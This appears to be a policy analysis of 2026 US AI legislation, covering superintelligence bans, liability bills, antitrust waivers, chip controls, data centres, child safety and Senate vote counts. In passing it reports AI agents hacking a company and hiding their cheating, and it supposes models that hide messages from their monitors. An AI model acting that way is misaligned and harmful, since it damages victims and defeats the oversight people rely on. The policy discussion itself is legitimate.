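The groups disagree about what the rules should be, as well as which government should make them (preemption). Four disagreements over the rules already divide people who otherwise work together: whether to ban dangerous AI or make companies pay for the damage it causes, how to treat China, whether to keep building data centres, and how a chatbot should determine whether a user is a child.

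Drafters can often settle a disagreement with a threshold, an exemption or a separate title (a self-contained part of a bill), but not when one side's demand would undo the other's. They can test a proposed compromise by writing it as a clause and applying it to a concrete case.

### Ban, licence or lawsuit

Senator Sanders and Rep. Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban. For less powerful systems, the bill works as a licensing law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced model and need its approval before releasing one.

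Most advanced work would stop until the department had staff and rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system built with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. They also could not deploy a covered system they had not yet released. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

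Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, nobody should let them build anything stronger. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, did not endorse it. Its representative Brendan Steinhauser credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

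The ban's reach depends on its wording, which the sponsors have varied. Their one-page summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which the best existing models arguably do. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds humans across most domains. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so a court might find that the ban already covered them.

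The pause has drafting problems too. If developers can't modify or fine-tune a covered model, they can't repair its safety flaws. Sanders and Casar could exempt changes that only reduce a risk. The end of the pause is harder to fix, because it would depend on rules issued by a secretary the president chooses. A president who ignored the law could leave the post empty and the pause would never end, while one who disliked the law could appoint someone to issue rules with no real requirements, which might end the pause within weeks. The bill would need to set minimum content for the rules and a fallback date for ending the pause.

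#### Paying for the damage

Senator Hawley wants to make AI companies pay for the harm their products do. On 1 October he and Senator Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

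Hawley had explained his reasons at a Senate hearing the day before. MeriTalk reports that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he objected to executives who warned of catastrophe while avoiding responsibility for harm. His principle was "if you break it, you pay for it".

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in autumn 2025, covers much more than hacking. It would classify AI systems as products. Injured people and state and federal attorneys general could sue a developer that designed its product carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise. A developer that sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product would be liable even if it had been careful. In most design cases, the claimant would have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative.

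The bill counts emotional distress as harm, so it would help a bereaved family as well as a hacked company. It would also leave stronger state protections in place. Encode endorsed the bill, saying it would hold AI to the standards that already apply to cars, toys and medicines, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

Safety advocates can't rely on lawsuits alone, because lawsuits come after the harm and no company could afford to compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Smaller cases are difficult too. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) describes an October panel where experts warned that responsibility becomes hard to assign when a user directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open-source model. They also warned against presuming criminal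 intent just because a developer's agent broke the law.

Companies can also shift the cost by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

#### Combining the approaches

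A coalition can support both a ban and lawsuits. Hawley has sponsored a bill requiring federal tests before release, and nothing in the Sanders–Casar summary limits anyone's right to sue. The dispute would be with the companies, which would want protection from lawsuits in return for accepting audits.

Under a clause in the AI LEAD Act, a court may consider a developer's compliance with safety laws, but a compliant developer can still lose. If a company followed its safety plan and passed every audit, but its agent then shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue. If the company had broken a safety law meant to prevent such attacks, the court would have to treat the product as defective. Audits would make lawsuits easier to win by exposing such violations. Drafters should name the frontier law in the clause, because a judge might not regard a law about developers' safety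 plans as a "product safety statute". They should also expect companies to write less down once plaintiffs can ask for the audit files.

Mandatory insurance is another possible compromise. The October panel discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, but also caps what they owe. A cap would contradict Hawley's principle. If Congress limited a developer's liability to $10 billion and an agent did $30 billion of damage to banks, the victims or the taxpayer would bear the other $20 billion. Insurance without a cap would avoid this conflict, and insurers would have their own reasons to inspect the models they covered.

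#### Letting the companies slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations on his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which is risky under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

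At the hearing, Hawley said "No to the antitrust exemption", and also opposed letting the companies write the regulations or collude further. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would protect themselves from competitors. Lina Khan, his Democratic predecessor, argued that existing laws were enough. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among smaller technology companies. Amodei called for a narrow waiver, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

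Some senators were willing to help. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The companies' public appeal later made the subject controversial.

Most officials who oppose an antitrust exemption accept a smaller measure. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies explained how companies could share information about cyberattacks. The agencies could issue similar guidance on AI, or the Justice Department could review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was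 sufficient for safety cooperation or needed clearer guidance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, antitrust advocates Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the companies' request as a ruse but still propose a way to structure safety talks.

A compromise clause could give developers legal protection to exchange test results, incident reports and defences against attack, but not to agree on release dates, training or prices. Suppose two companies find that their newest models hide messages from the software that monitors them. They could compare the evidence, but they would lose the protection if they then agreed to put off their next training runs until spring. Either could delay alone, or a federal official could order both to wait. Guidance from the agencies would protect them less than the clause, because it would not stop private parties from suing.

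Coalition members who want a pause can still side with Hawley against an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law already lets companies lobby Congress together for a slowdown, and they would need no agreement with each other if a statute imposed the same delay on all of them. The government, rather than the companies, would then decide when the pause ends.

### China: a treaty or a quarantine

When Sanders and Bannon shared a stage in September, Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. He later compared the treaty to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Curi reports that Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before the United States turned to regulation at home. NPR reports that he also demanded, "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China."

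Both men have to answer Republicans who cite China as a reason to do little. Speaker Johnson says Congress can't impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. The argument has support outside the party. Casar told reporters that people in the technology industry and elsewhere opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Early in 2026 Hassabis and Amodei had each favoured a pause or slowdown if other countries joined, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

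Limits on chip exports partly answer the objection, because China would find it harder to catch up during a US pause if it couldn't buy the best chips. Supporters of a pause therefore have as much reason to want the limits as Bannon does, and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence lists export controls among its tools.

Congress is already close to agreement on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January 2026. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain sales, giving Congress time to block them. In late November a proposed Senate amendment to the defence bill would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. The House version had nothing comparable, but the House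 Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted export controls in the final bill.

The disagreement returns over what would end the controls. Sanders's separate bill to halt data centre construction would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable AI laws, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. If China passed a strict AI law with safety reviews and worker protections, it could buy chips again under this clause. Someone who wants a treaty would see that as the purpose of the clause, but Bannon would see it as a surrender, so the clause satisfies both men only while China has no comparable law.

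A drafter could postpone the quarrel by requiring Congress to approve any relaxation of the controls. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, a sale would go ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution to block it. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of each chamber to be sure of winning. If a sale needed approval instead, Bannon's allies would have a fair chance of stopping it. Supporters of a treaty would lose little, because a treaty already needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

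A demand to expel Chinese researchers can't be met halfway, so a joint bill has to leave it out. A bill could require background checks for everyone who can copy a frontier model, whatever their nationality. That would deal with the risk of theft, but it would not satisfy people who object to the nationality itself, and civil-rights groups could hardly endorse a bill that did.

There is more room for agreement on inspections. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser has called in a conservative newspaper for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. A China hawk would need less trust in China to accept an agreement that relies on inspectors than one that relies on promises, although inspectors could still miss a hidden training run.

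### Jobs and data centres

Sanders and Bannon agree on data centres, but unions are divided. The unions of the electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers who build data centres want the work, while people who live nearby often want construction stopped.

Public opinion favours people who live near data centres. In a 2026 survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, with about 33 restrictive measures passing. Crowell & Moring puts the number passed at more than 40. Landes attributes the results mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so a senator can infer little from them about whether the same voters want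 audits of frontier models.

The strongest proposal to stop construction is the bill that Sanders announced in March 2026 with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt data centre construction, including upgrades and work already under way, until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. According to Congress.wiki's summary, that law would have to include federal safety review, protections for workers and the environment, and approval by local communities.

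Construction would therefore stay halted until Congress had settled nearly everything the coalition argues about. Promised worker protections are of little use to an electrician whose site has closed. Hawley, meanwhile, wants to ban driverless cars to protect unionised truck drivers, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). A truck driver could support a halt to AI that an electrician in another union would fight.

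Legislators have made more progress on who pays for the energy data centres use. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would also direct federal regulators to protect household customers from the cost of supplying data centres. Rep. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants data centres to pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Building-trades unions can accept this more easily than a halt, because construction would continue.

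A clause that makes a company pay the "full cost" of a data centre's power lines has to cover the case where the company leaves early. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for one data centre and plans to recover the money through the centre's bills over 30 years. If the company leaves after ten years, about $200 million remains unpaid, before interest, and the utility will ask other customers for it. A fair monthly rate alone would not protect those customers, so the clause would have to make the company pay in advance or post a guarantee.

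Paying for power lines does nothing about noise or water, which are local matters. Local voters have been winning those fights, so a federal bill could leave the choice of site to them. Senator Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would give tax benefits only to data centres that meet efficiency and sustainability standards. If Congress also made union-level wages a condition, environmental groups and building trades unions would both have a reason to defend the tax provision.

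Safety advocates can support all of this without putting it into a frontier bill. Stopping construction is a blunt way to control dangerous models, because developers could keep training them in existing data centres. Rules on the models themselves would let construction continue. A long pause on training would concern the building trades more, since companies that can't train new models may order fewer data centres, so an organiser should raise the subject with them before a bill's sponsor does.

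### Children, privacy and speech

Parents' groups want the GUARD Act's age checks on companion chatbots, but privacy groups object. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, lists groups that fight sexual abuse among the act's supporters. Reason quotes EFF's objection that every conversation "could feasibly be linked to your verified identity". Reason also cites AU10TIX, an identity-verification company whose own login credentials had leaked.

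The Judiciary Committee's version already lets a bank or device maker vouch for a user's age. A drafter could go further and add a clause that lets the provider learn only whether a user is over 18 and bars it from keeping any identity document. A 17-year-old could still get into a companion app on a parent's old phone, because the phone would report an adult user, and the provider would have obeyed the law. Parents' groups would have to accept some of these failures, and privacy groups would have to accept a record that a check took place, so that officials could tell whether the provider had done it.

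The drafter can also reduce the number of rules that depend on age. The GUARD Act would make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and that duty can protect adults and children alike without age checks. So can a rule against posing as a licensed therapist. A ban on romantic companions would have to depend on age, since few legislators would forbid them to adults and a court might not allow it. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornographic websites in 2025, but it relied on the states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from minors. It has not decided whether that reasoning extends to a chatbot that acts as a friend.

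Some groups worry about who will enforce a rule. LGBTQ organisations opposed the Kids Online Safety Act because a state attorney general might use the bill's child-protection duty against websites about gender and sexuality. The sponsors rewrote the bill so that only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce that duty. In February 2024 GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and several other LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union did not, because they objected to the duty itself.

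Enforcement still divides Congress. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on children's online safety. Lau and colleagues found that the broader bills split the parties over preemption and over who should enforce them. Democrats who want state attorneys general to keep their powers may therefore have to disagree with LGBTQ groups on this point.

The AI LEAD Act would revive the dispute because it would let state attorneys general sue and defines harm to include "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". An attorney general who disapproved of transgender people could sue a company because its chatbot told a teenager where to find a support group.

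A compromise could let state officials sue only over death, physical injury or financial loss, and leave claims about emotional harm to the people who suffered it. This would block the official's suit over the support group but allow one over a chatbot that had coached a child in self-harm. Some danger would remain, because a parent who disapproved of the support group could still sue. Deleting the words about distorted behaviour would reduce the danger further, and bereaved families would lose little because the same definition lists emotional distress and injury separately.

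### Which conflicts a drafter can split

The middle column of the table lists terms that each side could accept with some sacrifice. The right-hand column lists demands that one side can win only if the other loses.

| Conflict | A drafter can split | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, licence or lawsuit | Approval before release and liability afterwards, in separate titles; an exemption for safety repairs during a pause | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a licence to build it once it is proved safe |
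| Slowing down together | Protection for exchanging technical findings | Private agreements on pace and a ban on collusion |
| China | Chip controls, with a vote of Congress before anyone lifts them | Chips as a reward for a treaty and a permanent quarantine; the expulsion of Chinese researchers |
| Data centres | Who pays for power; wage standards tied to tax benefits | A national halt to construction and a promise of construction jobs |
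| Age checks | A yes-or-no answer on age; rules that protect users of every age; limits on who may sue | Proof of age from every user and a right to use any chatbot anonymously |

Putting a subject in a separate title of the bill helps only with the conflicts in the middle column. A bill with a treaty in one title and a quarantine in another would still give the State Department two opposite instructions. Partners can instead agree in writing that each may lobby for its own side in other bills, and that nobody will add the subject to the shared bill.

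That promise will not bind opponents of the shared bill. A senator who wanted to sink the bill could offer an amendment to expel Chinese researchers from AI labs. Populist supporters would find it hard to vote no, and progressives might abandon the bill if the amendment passed. As with any traded vote, the partners would have to promise in advance to oppose the amendment. They should also warn their members, because a vote against it will look like a betrayal to anyone who has not heard the reason.

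## Finding sponsors and sixty votes in the Senate

A coalition that has agreed on a text still needs senators to sponsor it and 60 votes to end debate. Bipartisan groups of senators have made two serious attempts at a frontier rule since 2025. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a complete bill but could not get a vote on it. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were better placed to arrange a vote, because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, but they could not agree on a text.

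### What set off the September rush

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Several House members introduced bills that month, but Senate leaders felt real pressure only in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

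Two days later Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to judge its models' risks. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of three rival companies agreed with him. AI-related shares fell around the world when markets opened the following Monday.

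Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to their leaders that week asking for immediate legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked another company, and concluded that Congress could not depend on what companies chose to report about themselves. Their argument for a binding rule is stronger than Coxon's forecast, because people who doubt the forecast can still want to be told about the next break-in.

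Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that cooperation between the parties now tends to follow a crisis, and gives the 2022 gun-safety law as one example. Congress passed that law about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden wanted to sign a bill, whereas in September 2026 Trump opposed new AI rules and the House was about to leave until after the election.

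### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938, a year before the rush. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories look after nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The programme would collect evidence on how likely a model is to escape control or help an enemy build a weapon. Testers would attack models as a hostile hacker would, and could do so in classified settings.

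Before releasing a model, a developer covered by the bill would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. But the bill sets no passing mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in testing. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could go as far as nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

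A coalition could therefore present S.2938 to cautious Republican senators as a way to gather facts before regulating, and to senators who advocate for safety as a way to give the government access to models before their public release. The bill's mention of nationalisation would frighten some of those Republicans, but a sponsor could delete it without weakening the tests.

On 15 September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that the hacking incidents had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley was milder with reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

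The bill did not get a vote before the recess. Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule, was working on a different bill.

### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

Thune and Klobuchar had taken an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress, and their new talks with Cruz built on that bill. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news feed, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Coxon's resignation revived the effort, and Semafor's sources, as cited in LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, described it as the main motive for the September talks.

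The terms are known only from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters:

- Duty of care: the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers of the most advanced models were taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks.
- Government testing: the secretary could send government auditors to test the products themselves.
- Blocked releases: the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
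- State override: states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

The negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" meant or how much power the government would have. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

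The senators also described the bill's purpose differently. Cruz wrote that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The incident that had put AI on the Senate's agenda involved OpenAI's agents but neither kind of threat, so a bill confined to those two dangers would have done nothing about it. A coalition asked to support the bill would need to check whether the text covered loss of control.

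Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and unhappy with them. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she posted her concerns on X on 9 September, just as the bill seemed to be gaining support. Cantwell opposes a light-touch approach and opposes overriding state law with a weak federal standard. On the Senate floor she asked for "independent testing and real safeguards". The coalition letter that ARI organised a week later set similar conditions as a minimum. The draft would have given the letter's signers something like mandatory standards and independent audits, but it would also have overridden state laws they wanted to keep.

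On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that senators might introduce the bill the following week. But on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both told Semafor that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that". By mid-November he was talking about the next Congress instead.

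The three senators had published no text when the talks stalled, and there is no sign that they have since. Outside groups such as unions, parents and safety advocates therefore had nothing to endorse or correct. They could lobby on rumours that state law would be overridden, but they could not check which state laws would be affected. An organiser in this position should ask for the override clause first, even in rough form, because the coalition is most likely to split over it.

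### One objection is enough

Two senators tried to avoid this process in September by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once if nobody objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company would decide whether to use the switch, while the AI Kill Switch Act in the House would also let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown.

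Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to the kill switch bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. A computing threshold would address Paul's example, though perhaps not his wider dislike of federal mandates.

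Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the same attempt on 29 September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which he had introduced with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. In the same week the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

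A failed request for unanimous consent shows where the objector stands but not the other 98 senators. Even the objector's motive can be unclear. Cruz may have been protecting his own negotiation from a bill with no Republican sponsor. Still, the procedure requires almost nothing of a sponsor, and it put Kennedy, a Republican, on record supporting a binding duty on developers.

### Why no law followed before the recess

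The calendar alone would probably have prevented a law. The House was in session for only one week before the election, and Speaker Johnson cancelled that week's last day of votes. The Senate had about three weeks. If a single senator refuses consent, leaders may have to go through cloture twice. If they file the first motion on a Monday, the Senate votes on Wednesday and can then debate until Thursday night before it takes up the bill. The second round lasts until the middle of the following week. The Senate could just have fitted in a bill with a finished text, but the House would have left before the Senate was done.

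Republican leaders were also in no hurry. Thune told reporters he would see whether his own bill "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

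Democrats have also delayed action on AI. After ChatGPT's success, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI in 2023. They led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, but Congress did little with it. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), two advocates argue that the secrecy helped kill the bills that followed, because neither the press nor the public understood them. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Secrecy is at best part of the explanation, since a children's bill also failed after years of public hearings.

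### Ninety-one votes and no law

That bill was the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote after hearings on how social media affects teenagers. It would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Bereaved parents lobbied senators in person. The Senate passed the bill 91–3 on 30 July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill. Paul, Mike Lee of Utah, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted no.

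A House committee approved a changed version that September. House Republican leaders feared that the duty would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, including conservative speech, and they never brought the bill to the floor. It died when that Congress ended. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in 2025, and it has not become law.

Ninety-one votes would have been enough to end a filibuster or override a veto, but they gave the sponsors no power over the Speaker. The count may also overstate support, because some senators could have voted yes expecting the House to stop the bill, and nobody can tell how many did.

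Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, is set to become Speaker of the House in 2027, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to keep a frontier AI bill off the House floor. The censorship objection is also weaker against a duty to stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon than against a duty covering what teenagers read. Opposition is more likely to come from Senate Republicans and the president.

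### The count for 2027

Republicans went into the November elections with 53 senators. Democrats took seven of their seats, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Alaska and Mississippi were still too close to call the next morning, when Stanton and Bickerton (2026) published *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*. Later counts gave Democrats a 56–44 majority, so they won those two as well. Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December had Democrats ahead in the House by 259 seats to 173, with three unsettled.

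| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of that chamber's Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of 173 | 18% |

The Republican columns assume that every Democrat votes yes. The party can lose 41 House members and still pass a bill there, but each Democratic senator who defects means one more Republican is needed. A Democrat may object on free speech grounds, as Wyden did in his 2024 vote. Some of the new senators come from states that had not elected a Democrat for decades, and may not want to be known for creating a new federal agency. If two Democrats refuse, sponsors need six Republicans to end debate and 13 to override a veto.

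Ending debate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so a Republican who stays away has in effect voted no. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If five Republican senators stay away and the other 95 vote, 64 votes are enough, and sponsors need eight Republicans instead of 11. A Republican who won't vote against the president openly might agree to miss the vote, so organisers should ask about this separately.

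Senate Democrats could also abolish the filibuster for legislation by a simple majority vote. In 2022 they tried to create an exception for voting rights, but two Democrats blocked it. Without a filibuster, a frontier AI bill could pass the Senate without Republican votes, but it would still need 11 of them to override a veto. The change would help only if the president were willing to sign the bill, or after he had left office.

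### Which Republicans

Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) lists Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Susan Collins as the four Republicans who opposed the 2025 moratorium. Sponsors need four Republicans in 2027 too, but they cannot count on the same ones. Collins lost her seat in Maine. Paul later opposed the kill switch as well, which fits a senator who dislikes both kinds of federal rule. Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026, so sponsors should not rely on her vote in the new Senate.

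The table lists the Republicans whose sponsorships, negotiations or objections give the best clues. The conditions in the last column are inferences from those actions.

| Senator | Evidence | In the Senate in 2027? | Likely condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Sponsored S.2938 and bills on liability | Yes | No antitrust exemption; no rules written by the companies |
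| John Kennedy, Louisiana | Sponsored a mandatory kill switch | Yes | Companies, not officials, control the switch |
| Todd Young, Indiana | Co-sponsored a 2024 bill with Cantwell to authorise the government's AI safety institute | Yes | The institute's tests were voluntary, so a binding rule goes further |
| Ted Cruz, Texas | Negotiated a duty of care and a power to block releases | Yes | Override of state law; a focus on biological and nuclear threats |
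| John Thune, South Dakota | Negotiated the same bill | Yes | Override of state law; no loss of ground to China |
| Rand Paul, Kentucky | Opposed the moratorium; blocked the kill switch | Yes | Prefers a study to a mandate |
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Opposed the moratorium; wrote an AI omnibus | Doubtful | Protection for children and performers |
| Susan Collins, Maine | Opposed the moratorium | No | |
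| Thom Tillis, North Carolina | Wanted industry to draft rules that Congress might then adopt | No | |

Hawley and Kennedy have sponsored binding duties on developers, so their votes and those of every Democrat would give a bill 58. Young would be the 59th. Sponsors would then need at least one more Republican who has never backed such a rule.

Cruz and Thune could supply the missing votes and would probably bring colleagues with them, since other Republicans may feel safer following their own leader. They would probably want the state override in return. Cantwell would oppose that unless the federal standard were strong, and many coalition members would oppose it even then. If the override gained ten Republicans and lost seven Democrats, the bill would get 59 votes and fail.

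The elections also changed the kind of Republican who remains. Collins was the only one from a state that Kamala Harris carried in 2024, and several others who lost had faced competitive races. Most of the 44 have more reason to fear a Republican primary challenger than a Democratic opponent, so advertisements from progressive groups will not worry them much. The Alliance for a Better Future, the bishops and conservative broadcasters have better access to them, and a coalition led in public by left-wing organisations would waste these partners.

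### Sponsors and committees in January

Klobuchar, the only Democrat taking part in much of the autumn's negotiation, is leaving the Senate to become governor of Minnesota. CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* (2026) reports her plan to appoint a senator to serve until a special election in November 2027. Her successor will presumably be a Democrat, so the count of 56 should hold apart from a brief vacancy, but the new senator won't have her years of work with Thune. Dick Durbin, Hawley's partner on the AI LEAD Act, is retiring too, so that bill needs a new Democratic sponsor. Hawley and Blumenthal are returning and can reintroduce S.2938 as soon as Congress meets.

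Cantwell, who criticised the talks from outside, is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz and would then decide which AI bills it considers. She published a framework in October, on the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Her framework would require developers to report loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failed safeguards and unsafe attempts to have AI improve itself, according to Crowell & Moring. This is closer to what safety advocates want than anything Cruz has offered. Cruz can no longer cancel a committee vote, as he did before the August recess, but he can still lead a filibuster.

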